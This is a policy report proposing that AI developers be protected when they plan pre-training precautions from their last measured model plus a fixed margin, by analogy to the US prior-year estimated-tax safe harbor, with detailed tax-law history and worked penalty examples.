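# Prior-year tax safe harbors as a model for protecting AI developers who rely on their last measured model

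## Duties that fall due before the facts are known

In the United States, freelancers have no employer to withhold income tax from their pay, so they pay estimated tax directly to the government in instalments during the year. The first instalment is due in mid-April and is normally a quarter of the advance payment for the whole year. But the year's tax depends on income through the end of December, most of which freelancers have not yet earned in April. Those who pay too little owe an underpayment penalty, which works much like interest on the shortfall.

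A developer of advanced AI models can face a similar problem. It may have to take precautions before it starts training a new model, such as notifying a regulator, assessing the risks or securing its computers against thieves. How much precaution is enough depends on what the finished model will be able to do, which nobody can test until the model exists.

US tax law addresses the freelancer's problem with a safe harbor, a provision that treats specified conduct as compliant without further inquiry. A freelancer who pays a set percentage of last year's tax on time owes no penalty, even if this year's income triples. AI law has no equivalent, and whether it could have one depends first on what a developer can know before training begins.

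### What developers can measure, and when

The models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude consist of enormous numbers of adjustable values, called parameters or weights. In a training run, computers feed the model data and adjust the weights step by step to improve its predictions. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in the run. An Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024). At that rate, a run of 10^25 operations, the number at which special duties begin in European law, would take about 53,000 such chips a week. Compute in the largest runs had been growing about fourfold a year.

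Most of the early work is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a vast collection. Developers then train it further, largely through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever scored well. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) writes that this later stage teaches models to solve science problems and write code, among other things.

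A capability evaluation is a test of what a model can do, such as whether it can break into a computer network unaided or guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. A capability threshold is a level of ability, measured or expected, at which legal or company duties begin. An evaluation needs a model to test, so it cannot take place before the training run. Developers can test unfinished versions along the way, but by then there are weights to steal, and the scores may understate what the finished model will do. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after pretraining can match the effect of a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. Belfield (2024) points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that people often learn of a capability only after training has ended, or even after the model is in use.

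Before training a model, a developer can roughly forecast its abilities from the compute and data it will use, as Caputo (2025) explains in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*. Empirical regularities known as scaling laws link these inputs to pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Loss falls reliably as the inputs grow, and lower loss tends to go with greater practical ability. Models still occasionally show abilities that nobody predicted.

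Reinforcement learning has made the forecast even less precise. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, so even a good forecast of loss does not establish what a model will be able to do. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), wants developers to adopt a version of loss as a shared measure and expects the next improvements in it to bring transformative new abilities. Pachocki does not know what those abilities will be and acknowledges that developers may not be testing for them today.

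### Compute or capability as the trigger

A duty that applies before a training run begins needs some figure to trigger it. Training compute suits this purpose because developers have to plan it. They reserve chips and electricity well ahead, so they can estimate the total before the run, and the firm that supplies the machines can confirm it without learning the developer's secrets. Heim and Koessler add that developers can't easily cheat by using less compute, since that generally produces a weaker model.

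Compute is a weak measure because it is only loosely related to danger. Heim and Koessler themselves regard it as a crude proxy for capability and a cruder one for large-scale harm. A small training run may produce a more dangerous model than a large one. The relationship also weakens over time, because better algorithms achieve the same ability with fewer operations. Effective compute corrects for this. If a new method needs half the operations to reach a given result, a run of 10^26 operations with that method counts as 2 × 10^26 of effective compute. The corrected figure tracks ability more closely, but someone has to estimate how much the algorithms have improved, and developers have commercial reasons to keep that secret.

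Capability thresholds track danger more directly than compute thresholds do. A model that can write cyberweapons needs strong protection against theft, however much compute was used to train it. Belfield agrees that capability would be the more direct basis for regulation. But a model can do harm or be stolen before anyone has found out what it can do. Heim and Koessler would therefore use compute as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, and capability evaluations to help decide which safeguards each of those models needs.

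This division makes sense once a model exists, but it leaves a gap before training. A compute threshold identifies the planned runs above the line but doesn't determine how much protection they require. Evaluations would help answer that, but their results arrive after the developer has had to choose its safeguards. Heim and Koessler do accept precautionary safeguards based on compute alone, provided the developer may drop them if they prove unnecessary. The law must still specify how heavy the precautions should be at the start.

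### Existing duties and new proposals

The European Union's AI Act already contains a duty that can fall due before a training run is over. Under Article 51(2), a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The provider of such a model, which is classed as having systemic risk, must evaluate it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware. The provider may argue that its model is an exception, but bears the burden of showing it.

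Article 52(1) requires the provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model meets the condition or "it becomes known that it will be met". The second date can come well before the training run reaches 10^25 operations. The Act's preamble justifies this on the grounds that providers plan training and allocate compute in advance, so they can know before training ends whether a model will cross the threshold. In Europe, then, a developer's own projection can already trigger a legal duty, but the developer has to project only the amount of computation, which is much easier to project than an ability.

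Caputo expects the 10^25 figure to matter more in practice than the word "presumption" suggests, because it gives officials a definite cutoff where the rest of the definition is vague, but doubts that it will catch models whose ability comes from newer reasoning methods. That depends partly on which compute is counted. The Act's preamble includes compute used for fine-tuning and other improvements before release. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining, partly because fine-tuning then typically used only about 1% as much compute. However, a pretraining-only measure would have missed most of what changed between GPT-4o and o3, which counts against their recommendation.

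The United States had a comparable duty under Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. It required companies to report ongoing and planned work on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and how they protected the weights. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Belfield, writing before the revocation, expected notice to be only a first step. In Belfield's view, regulators might later require a risk assessment before each large run, perhaps as a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, and might eventually require their approval for the run itself, as they do for rocket launches.

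*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on November 30, 2026, by the chief executive of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, outlines federal legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of the whole field. According to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), companies would have to assess the risks every time they begin to train a frontier model or put one to internal use. The government could block any commercial release or internal training run that presented an unacceptable risk to the public. A defined administrative process would guard against arbitrary decisions.

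In September, Amodei suggested controlling the pace by either capping the compute that companies spend on capabilities research or blocking models that reach a capability threshold without matching safeguards. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Pacing 2.0* that Amodei now prefers the block because it rewards companies for making models safer. Parekh describes the combined effect of the proposals as something close to a license to train. If so, an agency that wanted to stop a training run at the outset because the model would be too capable for its safeguards would have only a forecast of that capability. OpenAI's essay *People must remain in control of the future* also favors limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, but Parekh notes that it gives the government no role in enforcing them.

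Anthropic's conduct shows why some precautions cannot wait for test results. The company delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure model weights and improve the model's alignment (how well its behavior matches what its developers intend). *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei calling this delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. No security incident had prompted it. Anthropic had to judge how much security the next model would need before that model existed.

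Amodei also says in his essay that complying with AI legislation should not shield a company from liability for harm it causes by failing to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and strongly endorses this position in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. A safe harbor modeled on the tax rule need not conflict with it. The tax rule removes only the penalty for paying too little during the year, and an AI rule could likewise remove the penalty for preparing too little before a run while leaving injured people free to sue.

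### Three ways to handle an unknown figure

If a law requires precautions before training and matches them to the model's capability, developers must prepare before that capability can be measured. The strictest option is to make developers forecast the capability, prepare accordingly, and pay a penalty if the model turns out stronger. This encourages them to err on the side of caution, but whenever progress speeds up, it punishes careful forecasters along with careless ones.

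AI progress recently departed from its earlier trend. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits a trend to the loss figures of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. The figures improved by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, some seven times as fast. A developer that had extended the old trend in good faith would have been far off. Penalizing it for that error would be like penalizing a freelancer for failing to foresee in April a large contract that arrived in November.

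A milder law could require a reasonable forecast and later test whether the developer had taken proper care in making it. Sixteen companies accepted something like this in principle at the 2024 Seoul AI summit, when they committed to assess the risks of their models before and during training, as appropriate. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, suggests that they also disclose the capability level they expect, either to the public or to governments. Outsiders could compare that level with the planned compute, training time and dataset size, and ask questions if the figures were inconsistent.

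This approach has the advantage of using everything the developer knows. A company that planned an unusually large amount of reinforcement learning could not reasonably leave that out of its forecast. But Belfield accepts that perfect prediction is impossible, so some forecasts will be wrong. A regulator would then have to judge whether each error was honest, with the benefit of hindsight and from evidence held mostly inside the company. The developer could not be sure when it started training that it had done enough.

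The remaining option is for the law to name an objective, checkable figure as a proxy for the uncertain one. Whoever acts on the proxy is safe even if the real figure turns out quite different. For the freelancer, the proxy is last year's tax. The EU's compute threshold is also a proxy, but it brings developers under a set of duties, whereas a safe harbor gives those already under a duty a sure way to meet it.

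This report applies the third approach to AI. A developer could prepare for a planned training run by assuming that the new model will be as capable as its last measured model plus a fixed margin. It would then face no penalty for preparing too little, even if the new model proved more capable than that. Nobody appears to have published a proposal for exactly this rule, so the case for it has to draw on tax law, safe harbor theory and AI rules that already compare a new model with an earlier one.

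## How the US prior-year tax rule works

Section 6654 of the Internal Revenue Code, the main federal tax statute, sets the rules on estimated tax. These rules apply to freelancers and others whose income arrives with no tax withheld, such as people who live on interest, dividends or rent. The section specifies how much they must send to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) and when, and adds a charge to the tax bill of anyone who sends too little. The prior-year safe harbor is one clause of the section.

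### The required annual payment

The rule is based on the statute's "required annual payment", which is the lesser of 90% of the tax on this year's return and 100% of the tax on last year's return. The 100% rises to 110% for people whose adjusted gross income (total income minus certain deductions) exceeded $150,000 last year, or $75,000 for married people who file separately.

A quarter of the required annual payment is due on each of four dates: April 15, June 15, September 15 and January 15 of the following year. The IRS's *Underpayment of Estimated Tax by Individuals Penalty* matches the June instalment to only two months of income, April and May, and the January instalment to four. Tax that an employer withholds also counts toward the instalments, and the IRS treats it as paid in equal parts on the four dates unless the taxpayer proves otherwise. Someone with a salary and a side business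 who fell behind in the spring can catch up by having their employer withhold more in December, since a quarter of the extra counts as an April payment.

The smaller of the two amounts applies automatically after the year ends, so taxpayers don't have to choose in advance. If income falls sharply, the smaller amount is 90% of this year's tax, and if income jumps, it is the amount based on last year's tax. When that prior-year amount is 110% of last year's tax, it becomes the smaller one once this year's tax is more than about 22% above last year's (110 ÷ 90 ≈ 1.22). When it is 100%, the threshold is about 11%.

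In April, though, the taxpayer knows only the prior-year amount, from a return that is normally due the same day as the first instalment. According to the IRS's *Estimated Tax Penalties* (2025), a section of the manual its staff follow, this figure comes from the original return or from an amended one filed before the deadline. If an auditor later finds that last year's tax should have been higher, instalments based on the original figure are generally still large enough.

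A taxpayer doesn't owe the penalty if the tax left after withholding is under $1,000. A US citizen or resident also doesn't owe it if they had no tax liability for the previous year and that year was a full 12 months. For example, a student who owed nothing last year and sells a company this year can pay the whole tax when the return is due. Farmers and fishers have only one instalment, due January 15, and can skip it if they file their return and pay in full by March 1. Some taxpayers, such as those who didn't file a return for the previous year, may not use that year's figure. Congress has changed the percentages several times.

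### How the IRS computes the penalty

For each instalment, the IRS compares the required amount with what the taxpayer paid by the due date. It charges interest on the difference from that date until the taxpayer makes up the shortfall, or until the following April 15 if that comes first:

penalty on one instalment = shortfall × annual rate × fraction of a year outstanding

The rate comes from section 6621 of the same statute. It equals the federal short-term interest rate, rounded to a whole percentage, plus three percentage points, and the IRS resets it every quarter. For October to December 2026 the short-term rate was 4%, so the underpayment rate was 7% (IRS, *Internal Revenue Bulletin*, 2026). The underpayment rate will rise to 8% on January 1, 2027, and stay there until at least the end of March (James, *IRS increases interest rates for millions of taxpayers*, 2026). The IRS computed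 the new rate from October's short-term rate (Newsroom America, *IRS Raises Interest Rates for First Quarter of 2027*, 2026). The underpayment rate was 20% for most of 1982 and 4% for most of 2009.

The Treasury illustrates the calculation in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Addition to the tax in the case of an individual* with a taxpayer who paid $1,000 too little on each of the four due dates for 1972, when the rate was 6%. The charges were $60, $50, $35 and $15, for a total of $160. They equal simple interest for 12, 10, 7 and 3 months, the time from each due date to the following April 15. Interest on tax still unpaid after April 15 compounds daily instead.

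The IRS manual describes the charge as compensation to the government for the use of money it should already have had, and says its purpose is not to penalize the taxpayer. The statute calls the charge an "addition to the tax" and does not use the word "penalty".

### A worked example

Suppose a consultant had an adjusted gross income above $150,000 last year and owed $40,000 in tax. In January the consultant signs a contract that will more than double that income, and this year's tax comes to $100,000. The two amounts are:

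- 90% of this year's tax: 0.90 × $100,000 = $90,000
- 110% of last year's tax: 1.10 × $40,000 = $44,000

The required annual payment is the smaller amount, $44,000, so each instalment is $11,000. A consultant who pays $11,000 on each of the four dates owes no penalty. The remaining $56,000 is due with the return on April 15.

Without the prior-year clause, the requirement would have been $90,000, or $22,500 an instalment. Each payment of $11,000 would then have been $11,500 short. At an illustrative 7% throughout, the penalty would have been as follows:

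| Instalment due | Shortfall | Months until April 15 | Penalty at 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 15 | $11,500 | 12 | $805.00 |
| June 15 | $11,500 | 10 | $670.83 |
| September 15 | $11,500 | 7 | $469.58 |
| January 15 | $11,500 | 3 | $201.25 |
| Total | $46,000 | | $2,146.67 |

The actual rates for the 2026 tax year give a similar total. The IRS set 6% for April to June 2026, 7% for the rest of the year and 8% for the start of 2027. If the 8% rate continues to April 15, the total is about $2,240.

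In effect, the consultant borrows $46,000 from the government for an average of eight months, and the safe harbor waives the penalty that would otherwise serve as interest. The protection's value therefore depends on interest rates as well as on the rise in income. At the 20% rate of 1982, the penalty on the same shortfalls would have been about $6,130.

The safe harbor does not reduce the tax. The consultant still owes all $100,000 and must pay the remaining $56,000 by mid-April. Interest runs on any amount paid late, even for taxpayers with an extension to file, as James notes. A separate late-payment penalty can apply. Someone who treated last year's tax as a forecast of this year's and spent the difference would be in serious trouble, even though they owed no penalty for underpaying during the year.

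A small underpayment doesn't forfeit the protection either. Suppose the consultant had sent only $10,000 each time. The IRS would have measured the shortfall against the $11,000 instalment based on last year's tax, not against $22,500. At 7%, the charge on four $1,000 shortfalls would be about $187. The charge grows gradually from zero as payments fall below the safe amount, and there is no point at which the larger requirement returns.

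### What the taxpayer knew

The consultant in the example could use the prior-year amount despite knowing in January that this year's tax would be far above last year's. The statute requires only that the previous tax year lasted 12 months and that the taxpayer filed a return for it. The taxpayer's expectations are irrelevant, so the consultant need not make a forecast, keep notes to justify one or conceal the new contract. Even someone who deliberately pays the minimum to earn interest on the rest is protected.

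Good faith also makes no difference for people who pay less than both amounts. The Code of Federal Regulations imposes the charge "whether or not there was reasonable cause" for the underpayment. The IRS manual applies this even to income that the taxpayer could not have known about. For example, business partners may not learn their share of the profit until they receive a form called Schedule K-1 after the year has ended. The manual does not let them leave that income out of the calculation because the form came late. Such partners may miss the 90% figure even if they estimate carefully, but they can look up last year's tax and pay that.

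Section 6654 thus combines two of the three approaches to an unknown figure described earlier. The 90% branch is a strict forecasting duty with some tolerance for error: people who aim at this year's tax owe a penalty if they fall too far short. The prior-year branch is an objective proxy. The section largely omits the approach in between, a requirement to forecast with reasonable care, so the IRS doesn't have to decide whether the consultant's estimate was sensible in April.

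Tax law does excuse people for reasonable cause elsewhere. NC Bar Blog's *Penalty Waiver for Failure to Pre-Pay Penalties* contrasts section 6654 with section 6651, which covers people who file a return or pay a final bill late. The IRS can cancel those penalties for taxpayers who show reasonable cause and no willful neglect. For estimated tax, the statute provides only narrow waivers:

- The IRS may waive the charge where a casualty, disaster or other unusual circumstance would make it "against equity and good conscience".
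- It may also waive it for people who retired after reaching 62 or became disabled, in the same tax year or the one before. They must show that they had reasonable cause, so here the IRS does judge their conduct.

The IRS can also cancel a penalty that resulted from its own incorrect written advice, and it postpones due dates in federally declared disaster areas. Sometimes it waives the penalty for a whole group after a change in the law. In 2020, Congress retroactively changed the treatment of business losses from 2018. Some people had paid smaller instalments because they expected to carry those losses forward to 2019, and the IRS let them recalculate. For the 2018 tax year, it also waived the penalty for people who had paid at least 80% of their tax by January 15, 2019, temporarily relaxing the 90% figure. In both cases the same rules applied to everyone in the group, and the IRS did not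 have to assess each person's forecast.

Disputes are easy to settle because nobody has to decide whether the taxpayer took care. In a reply published by the Taxpayer Advocate Service, an independent office within the IRS, the IRS called it "relatively straightforward" to determine when this penalty and those of section 6651 apply, and noted that courts had ruled in its favor almost unanimously.

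### Paying on income earned so far

The prior-year amount is less useful to people whose income arrives late in the year. A consultant with a slow spring may struggle to pay $11,000 in April, even if a large payment is coming in November. For such cases, section 6654 offers the annualized income method, which bases each instalment on what the taxpayer has earned so far.

For the April instalment, the taxpayer multiplies taxable income for January to March by four to estimate income for the full year. The instalment is 22.5% of the tax on that estimate. The June instalment uses income from January to May, multiplied by 12/5, and is 45% of the resulting tax minus the instalment due in April. September uses eight months of income and 67.5%, and January uses the whole year and 90%, each time minus the earlier instalments. If the result is lower than the regular instalment, the taxpayer may pay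 the lower amount, but the difference is added to the next regular instalment.

Suppose the consultant's income in the first eight months points to a tax of only $24,000 for the year. The large contract then pays out in November, raising the year's tax to $100,000. The regular instalment is still $11,000 because it is based on last year's tax of $40,000.

| Instalment due | Annualized instalment | Regular instalment plus catch-up | Amount required |
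|---|---|---|---|
| April 15 | $5,400 | $11,000 | $5,400 |
| June 15 | $5,400 | $16,600 | $5,400 |
| September 15 | $5,400 | $22,200 | $5,400 |
| January 15 | $73,800 | $27,800 | $27,800 |
| Total | | | $44,000 |

The April figure is 22.5% of $24,000. Under the annualized method, the January instalment would be $73,800, which is 90% of $100,000 minus the $16,200 already paid. But the regular instalment plus the amounts postponed from earlier dates is only $27,800, and the consultant owes the smaller amount. The consultant has paid less in the first three instalments, but the year's total is still the $44,000 based on last year's tax.

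Without the prior-year clause, the consultant would have to pay the full $73,800 in January. The annualized method only delays payment until the income arrives, and the taxpayer must then catch up to the actual figure. The prior-year clause lets the consultant wait until April 15.

The annualized method also takes more work. Taxpayers who use it have to determine their income and deductions for each period and report them on a separate schedule of Form 2210, the form for this penalty. Partners need to know their share of the partnership's income at the end of each period. If the partnership doesn't supply the figures, under the IRS manual they still can't assign the whole year's share to the last period. In AI development, the closest parallel is testing a model during training and adding safeguards as its scores rise, which also depends on good interim measurements.

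### How many people are charged

The IRS imposes the penalty on millions of people every year. Its *Internal Revenue Service Data Book, 2025* records 15.7 million estimated-tax penalties on the returns of individuals, estates and trusts in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, totaling $12.06 billion, or about $770 each. The agency processed about 163 million individual returns that year, roughly ten for every penalty. At a rate of 8%, a $770 penalty corresponds to underpaying by about $14,000 over the year, in four equal shortfalls.

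More filers now pay the underpayment penalty, and the total has grown. About 10 million filers paid it in 2015, up from 7.2 million in 2010, according to *IRS penalizes more taxpayers for underpayment of estimated taxes*, a summary of newspaper analyses on the site of FairTax, a group that campaigns against the income tax. It quotes an IRS spokesman who put the total for fiscal 2016 at about $1.3 billion. The Washington Examiner's *IRS collected $7B in tax penalties last year, nearly quadrupling 2022’s figure*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports a total of $1.8 billion from 12 million taxpayers in fiscal 2022 and $7 billion from 14 million in 2023. The average penalty rose from around $150 to around $500 between those two years.

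Higher interest rates explain much of that increase. The underpayment rate rose from 3% at the start of 2022 to 8% by the end of 2023, so the same shortfall cost almost three times as much. But the average penalty has risen about fivefold since fiscal 2022, so the typical shortfall has probably grown too.

It is less clear why so many people are charged a penalty when last year's tax return gives most of them a safe figure to pay. Some may not know about the rule, and others may not have the money when an instalment is due. The Data Book doesn't break the penalties down by cause or count the taxpayers who avoided one by relying on last year's tax.

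The IRS seldom cancels or reduces estimated-tax penalties. In fiscal 2025 it did so for about 215,000 penalties on these returns, worth $253 million, equal to 1.4% of the number it imposed that year and 2.1% of the amount. For the penalty on late payment of a final bill, where reasonable cause is a defense, the corresponding shares were 13% and 42%. The comparison is rough because some of the canceled penalties date from earlier years and the IRS also cancels penalties for other reasons, such as its own errors.

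## Who may not rely on last year's tax, and how Congress changed the margin

The consultant in the earlier example could pay $44,000 toward a $100,000 tax bill because the rule for individuals sets no limit on how fast income may grow. But for two years in the 1990s, Congress barred many people whose income had jumped from using the prior-year amount, and it still denies large corporations most of the benefit. It has also repeatedly changed the percentage for high earners, often for reasons that had more to do with the federal budget than with taxpayers.

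### Taxpayers with no usable figure

Individuals can't use the prior-year amount if they filed no return for that year or if that tax year was shorter than 12 months. They must instead base their payments on 90% of the current year's tax. The statute gives no reasons, but the likely ones are that without a return there is no figure on record, and that the tax on a few months' income would make the next year's instalments too small. People who filed nothing because they owed nothing are usually protected by the separate exemption for people with no tax liability, so the no-return rule mainly affects people who should have filed and didn't.

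Section 6655 of the tax code, the counterpart for corporations, has the same two exclusions. They matter more there, since a company formed in October may end its first tax year in December. The section also excludes corporations whose previous year's return was not one "showing a liability for tax".

The IRS interpreted those words in *Rev. Rul. 92-54* (1992). The ruling concerns a company that lost money in 1990, filed a return showing no tax, and then owed $1,000 for 1991. It had paid no instalments, reasoning that 100% of zero is zero. The IRS held that it owed the penalty. An individual with the same history would have owed no penalty, because Congress left the phrase out of section 6654 and exempted people with no liability the year before. Congress also lifted the requirement for S corporations, whose owners generally pay the tax on the profits themselves. The IRS concluded that Congress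 must have meant the phrase to have a special effect on ordinary corporations.

The ruling does not explain why Congress would want that. One likely reason is that a zero often reflects a loss, which is a poor guide to the following year's profit. But the line is crude, because if the company had owed $100 for 1990, it could have paid $100 in instalments for 1991 and been safe.

As with individuals, a later correction to last year's return doesn't make a company's earlier instalments too small. The preamble to the Treasury regulations in *Corporate Estimated Tax* (2007) quotes a 1983 appeals court decision, *Evans Cooperage*, which said the rule's purpose was "to provide a predictable escape from any possible penalty liability". Under the regulations, an amended return affects only the instalments that fall due after the company files it.

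The IRS had also proposed that companies recompute last year's tax whenever Congress changed the tax rates. It dropped the idea after commenters objected that the statute no longer authorized it, so a company may rely on last year's figure even when a rate increase has made it too low. A similar choice would arise under an AI rule whenever evaluators replaced one capability test with a harder one.

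### Large corporations

A corporation counts as large if its taxable income reached $1 million in any of the three preceding tax years. Companies in the same corporate group share a single $1 million threshold, and a predecessor's income counts too. Losses carried over from other years don't reduce the income counted. A corporation therefore can't easily escape the definition by splitting up, reorganizing or having one bad year.

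Large corporations must pay 100% of the current year's tax in instalments, without the 10% tolerance that individuals get. The last instalment is due on December 15, before the year has ended. These corporations may base only the April instalment on last year's tax, and must add whatever they saved to the June instalment.

Suppose a large company's tax was $4 million last year and will be $10 million this year. In April it may pay $1 million instead of $2.5 million. In June it owes the regular $2.5 million plus the $1.5 million it held back, and it pays $2.5 million on each of the other two dates. This is in effect an interest-free loan of $1.5 million for two months, which saves the company $17,500 at 7%. If it could base all four payments on last year's tax, it would hold back $6 million in total and save about $289,000.

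A large corporation that can't rely on last year's tax can avoid guessing its annual profit by using the annualized income method. Individuals may use this method too, but the corporate version has a longer lag. The April and June instalments both use income from the first three months, the September instalment uses six months, and the December instalment uses nine. A company that pays this way owes no penalty on a surge of profit between October and December. Congress thus left large corporations a safe harbor based on measurements a few months old instead of last year's tax.

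Congress adopted this treatment in steps. In 1980 it required large corporations to pay at least 60% of the current year's tax, however small the previous year's tax had been. By 1991 the rule had its present structure. The share of current-year tax required of corporations rose from 80% to 90% in 1982 and, after some smaller changes, to 100% in 1993. The IRS now describes the prior-year amount as an option for "certain small taxpayers".

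### The growth test of 1991

Individuals kept the full prior-year rule until the end of 1991. Luchs's *New rules for estimated tax payments* gives the example of a married couple who postponed a land sale from December 1991 to January 1992 and made a gain of $100,000. Under the old rule, their 1992 instalments would not have included the $28,000 of tax on the sale, which would have been due on April 15, 1993. They would have had free use of the money for fifteen and a half months.

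According to Luchs, a Congress desperate for money to extend unemployment benefits identified this as a "loophole". In *Public Law 102-164* (1991), it restricted the prior-year amount for people who met three conditions:

- Their adjusted gross income for the current year was more than $40,000 above last year's.
- Their adjusted gross income for the current year was more than $75,000.
- They had paid estimated tax, or a penalty for not paying it, for at least one of the previous three years.

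The dollar figures were half as large for married people filing separately. Anyone who met all three conditions had to pay at least 90% of the current year's tax, with some adjustments. As with large corporations, these taxpayers could still base the April instalment on last year's tax but had to make up the difference afterward. The restriction took effect in 1992 and was due to expire after 1996.

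The first two conditions depended on income that the taxpayer had not finished earning, so in June people had to decide whether to keep paying the prior-year amount without knowing whether they still qualified for it. To reduce this problem, Congress let people use last year's tax for any instalment as long as their income to date, projected over the whole year, did not disqualify them. It also let minority partners, who often learn their share of the profit late, use last year's partnership income when working out whether their income had jumped.

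These allowances made the test fairer but more complicated. The IRS added a separate schedule to Form 2210 for affected taxpayers (*Instructions for Form 2210*, 1992). These taxpayers could not use the form's short method. The IRS estimated that the regular method took about four and a quarter hours, including record-keeping and learning the rules, compared with just over an hour for the short one.

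The test also created a cliff. Suppose that $40,000 of extra income raised a taxpayer's bill from $30,000 to $42,000. The taxpayer could pay $30,000 in instalments and be safe. One more dollar of income would have raised the required payments to about $37,800.

Congress repealed the test in 1993, three years before it was due to expire. The conference report on the *Omnibus Budget Reconciliation Act of 1993* shows that the House and Senate had both adopted the replacement, the 110% rule for high earners that still applies today. The new threshold depended only on the previous year's income, which taxpayers could read off a return. Someone whose income rose from $60,000 to $600,000 was once again fully protected.

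The figures below show how the successive rules would have applied to the consultant, whose tax rose from $40,000 to $100,000. They assume the income arrived evenly over the year and the consultant had paid estimated tax before.

| Rule in force | April | June | September | January | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1991: 100% of last year's tax | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $40,000 |
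| 1992–1993: growth test | $10,000 | $35,000 | $22,500 | $22,500 | $90,000 |
| 1994: 110% of last year's tax | $11,000 | $11,000 | $11,000 | $11,000 | $44,000 |

With the 110% rule, Congress gave up most of the money that the growth test would have collected early from the consultant, but the consultant could work out every payment in April.

The higher percentage also applies to high earners whose income has not grown, but it need not cost them much. Those whose tax stays at $40,000 can still pay 90% of this year's bill, and need to pay 110% of last year's only if they don't want to rely on a forecast.

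### A percentage that moved with the budget

The record contains little evidence that Congress chose the 110% figure to allow for a typical year's growth in income. In *Estimated Budget Effects of H.R. 2264* (1993), the Joint Committee on Taxation, which estimates the revenue effects of bills for Congress, listed the change as "Individual estimated tax simplification". It expected the government to lose $1.9 billion in fiscal 1994 and gain $2.6 billion in fiscal 1997. It projected the 1997 gain because the growth test would have lapsed by then, letting high earners rely on 100% of the prior year's tax.

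These sums reflect only when people paid their tax. A higher percentage for 2000, for example, brings in more money in April, June and September of that year. Taxpayers then pay that much less with their returns in April 2001, which is in the next fiscal year because the federal fiscal year ends on September 30. If the percentage later drops back, the government loses the gain.

Congress began using this effect in 1997. It removed the extra percentage entirely for 1998 instalments and scheduled a series of different figures for the years after that. It then revised the schedule in 1998 and again in 1999, as the amendment notes reproduced by CustomsMobile, a legal reference site, record. An older text of the U.S. Code's *26 USC 6654* gives the final schedule, but lists each percentage under the year before the one in which people paid it. By year of payment, the share for people with prior-year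 income above $150,000 was as follows:

| Year of the instalments | Share of last year's tax | Law that set it |
|---|---|---|
| 1994–1997 | 110% | 1993 |
| 1998 | 100% | 1997 |
| 1999 | 105% | 1997 |
| 2000 | 108.6% | 1999 |
| 2001 | 110% | 1999 |
| 2002 | 112% | 1997 |
| 2003 onward | 110% | 1997 |

The 1997 law set the figure for 2000 at 105%, the 1998 law raised it to 106%, and Congress raised it again, to 108.6%, two weeks before the year began. *Estimated Revenue Effects of the Chairman's Amendment* (1999), a table for the House committee that writes tax bills, covers an earlier version of that last change, which would have set the figure at 108.5% for 2000 only. The estimate was that this would raise $1.5 billion in fiscal 2000 and lose the same amount in fiscal 2001, netting to zero over five years. The table lists the change as a "revenue offset", meaning that it would help pay for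 other provisions in the bill.

A later proposal would have lowered the figures to 106.5% for 2000 and 106% for 2001. The Joint Committee on Taxation estimated that it would reduce revenue by $840 million in the first year and $1.56 billion in the second, then regain the $2.4 billion in the third. Both estimates imply that each percentage point moved about $600 million from one fiscal year to another.

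Congress has also lowered the percentage to help taxpayers. For 2009, during the recession, it let people with prior-year income under $500,000, most of it from small businesses, pay only 90% of the previous year's tax, according to a Treasury regulation reproduced by Tax Notes. A 2006 act changed the size of certain instalments in 2006, 2012 and 2013 for corporations with at least $1 billion in assets. In 2012, Congress repealed a number of such changes.

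Nothing in these documents ties 105%, 108.6% or 112% to evidence about how quickly high earners' incomes grow. Anyone choosing a fixed margin for AI models therefore can't treat 110% as a tested estimate of normal growth. The tax system can tolerate an arbitrary margin because an error costs the government only some interest.

### The 115% election for foreign income

One provision of section 6655 comes closer to a measurement plus a margin for growth. US companies must report certain profits of foreign companies in which they own shares, even if the foreign company has paid out nothing. Because the amount can be difficult to determine during the year, Congress in 1994 let corporations that use the annualized income method assume that this income will equal 115% of the amount on last year's return and arrive evenly over the year.

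For the April and June instalments, the company uses the return from two years earlier. Congress gave no reason in the statute, but a company with an extension may not have filed last year's return by June, and it is more likely to have the figure by September.

A company that reported $10 million of this income two years ago and $12 million last year would base its April and June instalments on $11.5 million and its September and December instalments on $13.8 million. If this year's amount turned out to be $30 million, the company would owe no penalty for leaving out the difference. Over a two-year gap, the 15% margin allows for growth of only about 7% a year.

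The margin does not apply to shareholders that own half or less of the foreign company, or to individuals who make the equivalent choice under section 6654. Both use 100% of the earlier figure. Congress may have asked more of controlling owners because they can see the foreign company's accounts and influence when it earns the income, although no reason appears in the statute.

Large corporations may use this election even though they generally can't rely on last year's tax. It covers only the part of their income that is hardest to measure on time, and the rest of the calculation uses the current year's results. Under an equivalent AI rule, if evaluators had not finished testing a developer's latest model, the developer would use the previous model's result plus the fixed margin.

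### Excluding payers by size or by growth

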